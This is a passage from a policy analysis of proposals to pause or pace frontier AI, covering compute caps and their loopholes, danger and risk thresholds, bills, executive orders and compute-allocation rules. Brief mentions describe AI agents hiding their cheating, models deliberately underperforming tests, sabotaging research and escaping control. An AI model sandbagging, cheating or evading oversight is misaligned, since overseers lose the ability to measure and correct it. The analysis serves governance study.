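Another reason for a low limit is the delay before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI expected to be one or two years from its proposal. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal. MIRI also thought that existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help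 with biological or chemical weapons. It describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available before the agreement, is not enough for superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced the great powers to scrap dozens of them. The comparison is imperfect because their draft would not require companies to scrap any models. Model X's developer could keep selling it, while no newcomer could legally train a rival with more than a tenth as much compute. Downloadable older models would provide some competition, but the draft would still protect companies that had trained large models before it took effect.

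### Small clusters and repeated runs

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without registering them. Scher and colleagues say that such a cluster would need about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's top speed to about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and 50% utilization. The calculation is:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

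10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 731 days

So the claim is correct under its assumptions, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". The run would take two and a half years at 40% utilization, or four years with 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

Small clusters are more useful for further training an existing model. Article IV bans "any post-training run exceeding the Strict Post-training Threshold", which limits each run, but no clause limits their total. A developer could give Model X ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10^23, without breaking the cap. But inspectors would have to approve each run, and either country could refuse.

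Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The 16 unregistered chips could complete a run just under that size in about a week, or roughly 50 a year, totaling nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit. A government could argue that a planned series is one run, because the draft defines a run as any "computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters. It would be simpler to add a sentence that counts all of a model's post-training since the agreement took effect toward the limit.

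### What goes into the total

Any cap also needs rules for what counts toward it. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including training a teacher model, generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for training) and runs that the developer abandons. Otherwise, they argue, companies will move as much work as possible into whatever category is exempt. For example, the direct cost of under $6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model left out the cost of the teacher model that had helped to improve it.

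The proposal's exemption for openly released models would not cover a developer's own recent releases. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart the compute count at zero. The proposal would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. This would remove one obstacle to safer successors to Model X, provided the developer could show auditors that the work didn't also make the model more capable.

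As Casper and colleagues describe it, the Frontier Model Forum's guidance is narrower, counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned runs. The EU's AI Act falls somewhere in between. Recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation, and its broad wording might also cover abandoned runs, though it does not mention them.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its final training run and abandons three earlier runs of 10^24 FLOP each. It also uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher model and 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate training data with that model.

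| Counting rule | What it counts | Total | Under a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Final run | 8 × 10^24 | Legal |
| Recital 111, read narrowly | Final run and synthetic data | 8.5 × 10^24 | Legal |
| Recital 111, read broadly | The same, plus abandoned runs | 1.15 × 10^25 | Illegal |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything, including the teacher | 1.55 × 10^25 | Illegal |

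The totals differ by a factor of almost two for the same model. Casper and colleagues' rule would be the hardest to exploit, so it suits a cap best. Its drawback is that a developer whose run crashed halfway would lose part of its allowance. Casper and colleagues would also set a separate limit on cost, because human-written data takes no compute but is much more expensive than machine-written data, which takes a lot.

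Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. The first reason no longer holds for models like Composer 2.5, whose compute went mostly into post-training.

Scher and colleagues' draft counts operations within a run that changes a model's parameters, including large searches in which a developer tries many training settings. It has no clause that adds the compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model. If the law converted every operation into its 16-bit equivalent, a developer could halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers, so the draft uses the converted figure or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

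### The draft against the usual workarounds

The workarounds for a capability-relative pause have mixed results against MIRI's draft:

- **Further training:** the post-training cap would stop a single run like the first phase of R1's reasoning training, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but not the same training split into approved smaller runs.
- **Distillation:** a developer could train a student on Model X's answers with up to 10^24 FLOP, as long as the technical body had listed the technique.
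- **Inference:** the training caps do not limit the compute people use to run existing models, although a few dozen times the usual amount can make up for a tenfold gap in training compute.
- **Scaffolds:** the training caps do not apply to scaffolds or ensembles, because these leave the models' parameters unchanged.

These gaps matter less for MIRI's draft than for a pause at Model X. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it can still succeed if a small model with a good scaffold matches X. But the draft depends on older models being safe to run in any quantity. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research themselves. That assumption looks weaker now that Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can advance superintelligence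 in this way, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive monitoring.

Article VIII also leaves it unclear whether research on inference would be banned. Its commentary says a ban would need to cover better algorithms for running models, but the article itself lists only training methods, chips and ways to escape monitoring. The list is not exhaustive, so the technical body would have to decide whether publishing a better scaffold was legal.

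### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also secretly break the cap by dividing the work among many small sites. Training normally happens in one large data center because the chips exchange huge amounts of data. The DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) family of methods reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes and continue from the result.

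Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer whose sites each had no more computing power than 16 H100s. The sites communicated over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, and the developer had about two years.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in a well-designed central run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
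| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Spreading training across many sites becomes wasteful at large scale. Averaging many copies of the model loses some of what each has learned, and the limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the amount of data. At 10^25 FLOP, this costs about three times as much as training in one place, which a determined government or a rich company could afford.

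The draft's wording covers this, so the problem is detection. Chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster wherever they are, so even the two-site version would have to register. The draft also limits the memory of unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes. Each of the 34 sites in Rahman's cheapest route to 10^25 has 2,304 gigabytes, so each would be illegal on its own. The sites in the cheapest route to 10^24 have exactly 1,280 gigabytes, the most allowed.

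Rahman's larger figures are extrapolations. The largest published model trained with DiLoCo used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates combined at most 16 copies of the model. But the 10^24 FLOP run, which would break MIRI's cap, needs only two copies. Watching internet traffic would probably not expose it, because the sites need less bandwidth than an average American household has. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips from the factory, limiting memory as well as speed, and rewarding whistleblowers.

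### Margins, updates and first filters

Heim and Koessler play down disputes over how to count compute because the amount used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. Under a cap, however, growth stops and developers train up to the limit, so a 30% error can decide whether a model is legal.

A wide margin makes such errors less serious. If models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, a developer that reports half its true compute is still far below the dangerous level. But the margin shrinks as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A hundredfold margin would last about four years if that compute fell threefold a year, and two years if it fell tenfold.

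Regulators would therefore have to update the cap. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it. Ordinary lawmaking is slower. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi.

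Another option is to limit the result of pretraining instead of the compute it uses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Better data and algorithms reduce this error, so the limit would account for them without being updated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on Anthropic's behalf that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One weakness is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and add a great deal of capability afterwards.

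Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. A low threshold would identify models that might be dangerous, and regulators would then examine each one before deciding what its developer had to do. A pause could work the same way if developers needed permission for any run above, say, 10^24 FLOP, and regulators tested the model during training. This would block fewer harmless models than a ban at the same threshold, so the threshold could reasonably be set lower than a ban's. Regulators would still need a standard other than compute for deciding when to refuse permission.

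## Thresholds of danger and risk

A regulator who tests models before granting permission has to know what result would justify a refusal. A law could supply the answer directly and stop any system that is dangerous enough, whoever built it and however it compares with Model X. Such a law could set its limit at:

- a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help;
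- an end state, such as superintelligence, that nobody may bring about;
- a level of risk, meaning the estimated probability that a company's activities will cause a catastrophe.

Any of these thresholds would exempt tumor detectors and recipe-writing models and allow a safer successor to Model X. The regulator would have to decide where danger begins, which is harder than deciding how to weight an overall score but more relevant.

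### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers stop work whenever a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. Their scheme, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such an ability, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
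3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would not only stop new training runs but also stop fine-tuning the failed model, restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose parameters are public, so participants would have to keep their frontier models closed. The ban on fine-tuning the failed model in step 2 needs an exception, because fine-tuning is one of the ways that Alaga and Schuett suggest for making the model safer in step 4.

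They leave open what makes two models "similar", mentioning architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. If a new model fails a hacking test, and Model X has the same architecture and half the training compute, deciding whether Model X counts as similar brings back the problem of comparing models. It would be simpler to give Model X the same hacking test and restrict it only if it comes close to failing.

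The scheme also applies only to frontier models, which it defines partly by how close they are to the best existing ones. A small model distilled from a larger one could retain a dangerous skill but go untested, because it is too weak at everything else to count as a frontier model.

Alaga and Schuett do not propose a pass mark either. They want it high, because a pause is drastic, but not so high that dangerous models pass. Some of this tension is statistical. Suppose a model is dangerous if it succeeds in 10% of simulated network attacks, and testers run 20 attempts and fail any model that succeeds even once. A dangerous model then has a 12% chance of passing (0.9^20), while a much weaker one that succeeds 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing. With 60 attempts and a limit of two successes, these error rates fall to about 5% and 2%. More testing can't determine whether 10% was the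 right threshold for danger, though.

Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous a model must be to justify a pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous abilities, and 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones, but the survey question did not define "sufficiently".

The scheme could be enforced through public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor shared by several developers, or law. A contract could breach antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. A shared auditor might reduce that risk, and a legal requirement would reduce it more.

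### "Could be easily modified"

President Biden's 2023 executive order, as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, gave three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The order also covered models that "could be easily modified" to show such abilities.

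The added phrase matters most for fine-tuning. Suppose Model X contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but is trained not to reveal it. A criminal removes that restriction by fine-tuning a copy with 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $100 at $10 million per 10^25 FLOP. If the law covered only what a model does as sold, it would count the criminal's copy as dangerous but not X. With the phrase, X meets the definition before anyone fine-tunes it, so the law's duties apply to its developer. The order also stated that a model meeting the definition was still covered if its developer had added safeguards for users.

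The phrase is less effective against distillation, because training a new model on X's answers isn't obviously a modification of X. The definition also required at least "tens of billions of parameters", so it would have excluded a student model with 4 billion parameters, however dangerous that model was.

A regulator could make "easily" precise by setting a budget. For Model X, an easy modification might be anything a competent team could do in three months with 10^23 FLOP, or about $100,000 of training. Testers would then spend that budget trying to make X dangerous. This would be slow and cost far more than an ordinary benchmark, but the regulator could test whether X is easily made dangerous instead of arguing about what "easily" means.

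### The classified threshold of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created the category of "covered frontier model", to be defined by a classified test. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, describes the order as a marked change of direction for an administration that had resisted AI oversight. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the test, which would measure advanced cyber abilities, and to choose the threshold.

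A model that crosses the threshold can still be released, but the developer first gives the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls it a licensing requirement in practice because no leading laboratory could sensibly refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

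If a pause used a threshold like this one, secrecy would make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions or deliberately stop just below the pass mark. But the protection weakens each time the developer submits a model and learns the result. If scores on the developer's own hacking test track scores on the secret one, seven well-chosen submissions could locate a pass mark on a 100-point scale to within a point. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from pointing out if the testers used a poor scaffold or too few tokens. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, it would also miss a model that is dangerous only in biology.

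Secrecy causes a bigger problem for developers who want to obey. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government may never release the benchmarks. In a voluntary review, a company that is unsure can submit its model. Under a pause with criminal penalties, its engineers could commit a crime without being able to find out beforehand. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid.

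Anthropic faced such uncertainty in June 2026, when the government used export controls to force two of its models off the market. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the directive came three days after Fable 5 launched and followed a dispute over a possible jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system "arbitrary" and criticized it for acting after the fact.

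The government could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a certain kind of network with a certain budget, publish some sample tasks, and keep the actual test tasks classified. Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam secret.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence outright. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to have them. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

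The bill itself seems to set a higher threshold than the summary does. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An AI exactly as good as people at everything would therefore be illegal under the summary's definition but perhaps not under the bill's.

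Either definition requires deciding which people to compare the AI with. Suppose Model X beats an average adult in 30 out of 40 kinds of mental work, a typical professional in 18 and the best expert in 3. It outperforms humans in "most" of them only when compared with the average adult. The clause about destroying humanity avoids this problem, but nobody can directly test whether an AI could do that, so regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests.

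The bill combines the permanent ban with a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. Stan says the sponsors' detailed summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Model X would be exactly at the limit. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

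The temporary part of the pause is a compute limit, so a rival using 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could carry on. The pause's length would also depend on staffing and rulemaking rather than on danger. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is weaker than a ban. Banning precursors makes sense if superintelligence would be too dangerous to test, but existing models may already have some of these characteristics. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their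 cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The department would have to decide how much deception is too much, which amounts to setting an ability threshold.

Under the bill, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, however. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted a "more measured approach".

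### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. In the last and most ambitious of its four options for pacing, a company would have to keep the existential risk from its operations below a set level, for example 1% a month. Several outside assessors, given the same access as employees, would each estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

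The estimate covers the whole company, so it can include factors that a test of one model misses, such as weak monitoring or a plan to run thousands of agents. It also gives companies a reason to take precautions, because a company could lower its estimate by withdrawing a misaligned model, keeping its models' reasoning readable, or agreeing with rivals to use safer methods that are ten times less efficient.

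The 1% comes from a rough calculation. The group imagines that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each gives a total of:

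1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

This works only if the period still lasts 18 months. If regulation lengthened it to 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of 60%, and the government would have to lower the cap to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. The total also rises with the number of companies. Ten companies at 1% each would create a risk of almost 10% a month. A government could avoid both problems by limiting the total risk for the whole period and dividing that limit among the companies.

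The AI Futures Project admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the failure would end human control over the future rather than destroy one aircraft. The group defends the figure by arguing that even 1% may be very hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

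Assessors will disagree, perhaps widely. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.6% and 3%. The simple average is 1.27%, which is over the limit. If the most pessimistic assessor gets a weight of 20% and the others get 40% each, the average is 0.92%, which is under the limit, so the company may continue. The proposal uses the same weights for every company, which prevents one kind of favoritism but doesn't establish what the weights should be. The government should at least fix them before it sees any estimates. Nobody can build a record of predicting extinction, but the government could also adjust the weights according to how well each assessor predicts smaller events, such as security incidents.

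The group also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. It adds that a cap on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund long-term safety research. The existing outside reviews that might serve as a model are not yet adequate, it says, because at least one prominent example gives no numerical estimates of risk.

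### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also uses a risk threshold, but a very different one. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

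Independent evaluators on a government register would look for such threats and report them to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

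The harm that Anthropic's draft requires is tiny compared with extinction, but the word "imminent" makes the test much harder to meet. A 1% chance of killing everyone within a month amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The AI Futures Project's cap would stop a company at that level of risk, but a judge might well decide that a harm with a 1% chance of happening is not imminent.

Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June, and is a sensible safeguard for products already on sale. But if this were the only power to stop a model, it would come too late for most of what a pause is meant to prevent. The company that drafted the proposal would also be among those it governs. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government itself halt the release of dangerous models.

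### Fine-tuned, distilled, long-running and scaffolded systems

In principle, a danger threshold applies however a system became dangerous. In practice, each proposal handles the workarounds differently.

| Proposal | Fine-tuned Model X | Student distilled from X | X with far more inference compute | X in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI scheme | Covered if somebody tests it again | Covered only if it is a frontier model or "similar" to a failed one | Depends on the test budget | Depends on the test setup |
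| Biden's definition | X is covered in advance if the change is easy | Not covered if it is small | Probably covered | X is covered in advance if the scaffold is easy to build |
| June 2026 order | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban | Covered if superintelligent | Covered if superintelligent | Covered if superintelligent | Covered if superintelligent |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Included in the company's risk | Hard to include if outsiders do it | Included | Included |
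| Anthropic's draft | Only if the threat is imminent | Only if the threat is imminent | Only if the threat is imminent | Only if the threat is imminent |

Whether a model crosses an ability threshold depends heavily on how it is tested. Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate at simulated network attacks. Model X succeeds 2% of the time on its own, 5% after fine-tuning, 4% with a larger token budget and 6% in a good scaffold. A regulator who tried these improvements one at a time would approve X. But all three combined might raise its success rate to 15%, so the test has to combine them, as a real attacker would.

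Distillation may also produce too many models to test. A student model that reaches 10% is over the limit like any other, but somebody has to find it among tens of thousands of modified models online. A regulator would need an easy way to choose which to examine, such as testing any student whose teacher came close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project sees a similar gap in its own proposal. If a rival distills or steals a company's model, a monthly estimate may not include the danger this creates outside the company. The group therefore thinks slowing capabilities directly may sometimes work better than capping risk.

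### Late tests and disputed results

Tests can show that a model is dangerous only after it exists, so the usual solution is to test during training and leave a safety margin. If a 10% success rate would be dangerous, the developer might have to stop at 2% and add protections before continuing. The AI Futures Project's assessors could also object to a planned training run before it began. Both measures depend on forecasts, and a model might deliberately underperform to stay below the limit. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having AI reviewers search its training for signs of it.

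A developer also has good reason to dispute a threshold once its model reaches it. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so such a model could arguably have met the definition in the sponsors' summary that day. But even a company that uses the term in a product launch would surely deny in court that its model qualifies. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

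Lawmakers can't prevent these disputes, but they can decide whether the model keeps running during one. If it does, the developer gains from every month of delay. A law could instead suspend the model automatically when it fails a test with a published pass mark, and give the developer 30 days to challenge the result before an independent panel. A false alarm would then cost an honest company up to a month of sales, which is a good reason to pay for 60 attempts instead of 20.

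## Limits on what companies do with their computers

A government could also limit the work that produces better models, instead of testing the models themselves. An AI company uses its chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. If a law restricts training and experiments, an auditor has to find out what the chips are doing, but nobody has to decide whether the resulting model is more powerful than Model X or dangerous enough to stop.

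The AI Futures Project proposed three rules of this kind in August 2026, in the same post as its cap on monthly risk.

### All compute to customers

The simplest rule is a temporary pause during which frontier companies could use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. They would have to leave idle any compute those customers did not need. Model X's developer could keep selling X, but it could not train a successor, fine-tune X or use X to generate training data. A rival with a much weaker model would face the same rule.

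This pause bans all training, so it doesn't require ranking models. If it had covered DeepSeek in 2025, nobody would have had to ask whether R1 was more powerful than GPT-4. It would also stop covered companies from doing the small training runs, fine-tuning and distillation that fit under a compute limit.

However, the rule leaves no compute for safety research or for training a version of X that refuses more dangerous requests. The AI Futures Project would like to allow some, but thinks this would complicate the pause because safety research is hard to distinguish from other research. Engineers would also keep finding more efficient ways to run models, and companies might stockpile generated data for later training. The group therefore sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

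### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second rule would let some research continue. It might require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, which includes all work that makes models more capable, such as training runs, experiments and research by AI agents. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them for this.

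Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its products would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's newest code, because they would have to reveal it. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress. Even then, the group assumes that the published work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

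Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. In a simulation of a period of rapid progress, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Even the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most about one more percentage point. That would be an argument against reserving 70% for customers. However, the simulated regulator cannot delay any new capability beyond a deadline, which limits how much cutting research can achieve. The result also depends on how quickly safety research produces benefits, which Gan had to assume.

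### Waiting periods for AI research

The third rule limits which models a company may use in its own AI research. AI already does a good deal of this work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If better models build still better ones, progress may keep accelerating, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. To slow it, the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training.

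Suppose Model X finished training in January and its successor, Y, in June. In November the developer could use X for research, but it would have to wait until the following March to use Y. Customers could use Y in the meantime, so the public would get each model before the company's own researchers did. The wait would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to object, because if they are right, the developer would lose little by waiting.

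A model's date is easier to check than its capability score, but only if the model has a single date. Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours. If every update restarts the nine-month wait, the company can never use the latest version for research, but if updates don't count, it can keep improving a model that has already completed the wait. The group also suggests a ceiling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would avoid this problem but bring back the weaknesses of a single score.

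Amodei proposed a milder version in his November essay, a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. He wanted to distinguish ordinary help, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal. Any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would be subject to a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

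Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted by Häggström). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work can still use the model. The legal version covers only "significantly" more capable models, so a series of small improvements might never trigger it. Anthropic's wording leaves out "significantly", so it is stricter in that respect.

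Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The estimate for a 14-day wait assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
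|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. A simpler calculation also suggests that the 14-day wait would have a small effect. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

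Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because six weeks may matter a great deal to a company's sales, while its researchers keep finding better methods during the wait and can use them all when training starts. Lifland calls this buildup a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), and prefers rules that slow the research as well as the training runs.

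### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

Before a government can limit how companies use their compute, it has to know how they use it now. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system of accounts for this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, what it was for and how many chip-hours it took.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help make models more capable.
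3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

Their example compares an invented company's accounts before and after it shifts compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
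|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total that counts as capability work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. Simpler auditing would be less accurate if companies did this. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reports using the permitted 20% for capability research could really be using 26%, almost a third more than the rule allows. That error is tolerable for a rule meant to slow progress, but much too large for the August proposal, which allows only 5% for capability research.

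In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by a year. They consider that too short to make AI safe, and would use the time to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies would also take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped completely. A national rule could therefore gain some time, but a longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

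In August the group recommended either minimum shares or a waiting period. By late November, Lifland and Dean thought it would be best to combine a compute cap with a waiting period, if politics allowed it (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). The cap slows research at once, while the waiting period has more of its effect later, when AI does most of the research.

### A smaller share of more chips

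A limit on the share of compute does not limit the amount. Suppose Model X's developer has 1 million chips and uses 66% of them, or 660,000, for capability research. A new law cuts the share to 20%, or 200,000 chips. If the company then expands 3.3-fold:

20% × 3.3 million = 660,000 chips

Capability research is then back to its old size, which would take about 13 months if the company tripled its chips every year, or 21 months if it doubled them. The law would still have an effect, because at the old share the company would by then be using almost 2.2 million chips for this research. But to hold the research at 200,000 chips, the government would have to cut the share to about 6%, which is no larger than the possible auditing error. It would be simpler to cap the number of chips, or chip-hours, that a company may use for capability research.

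How much a cut slows progress depends on what else research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers and compute jointly produce better software:

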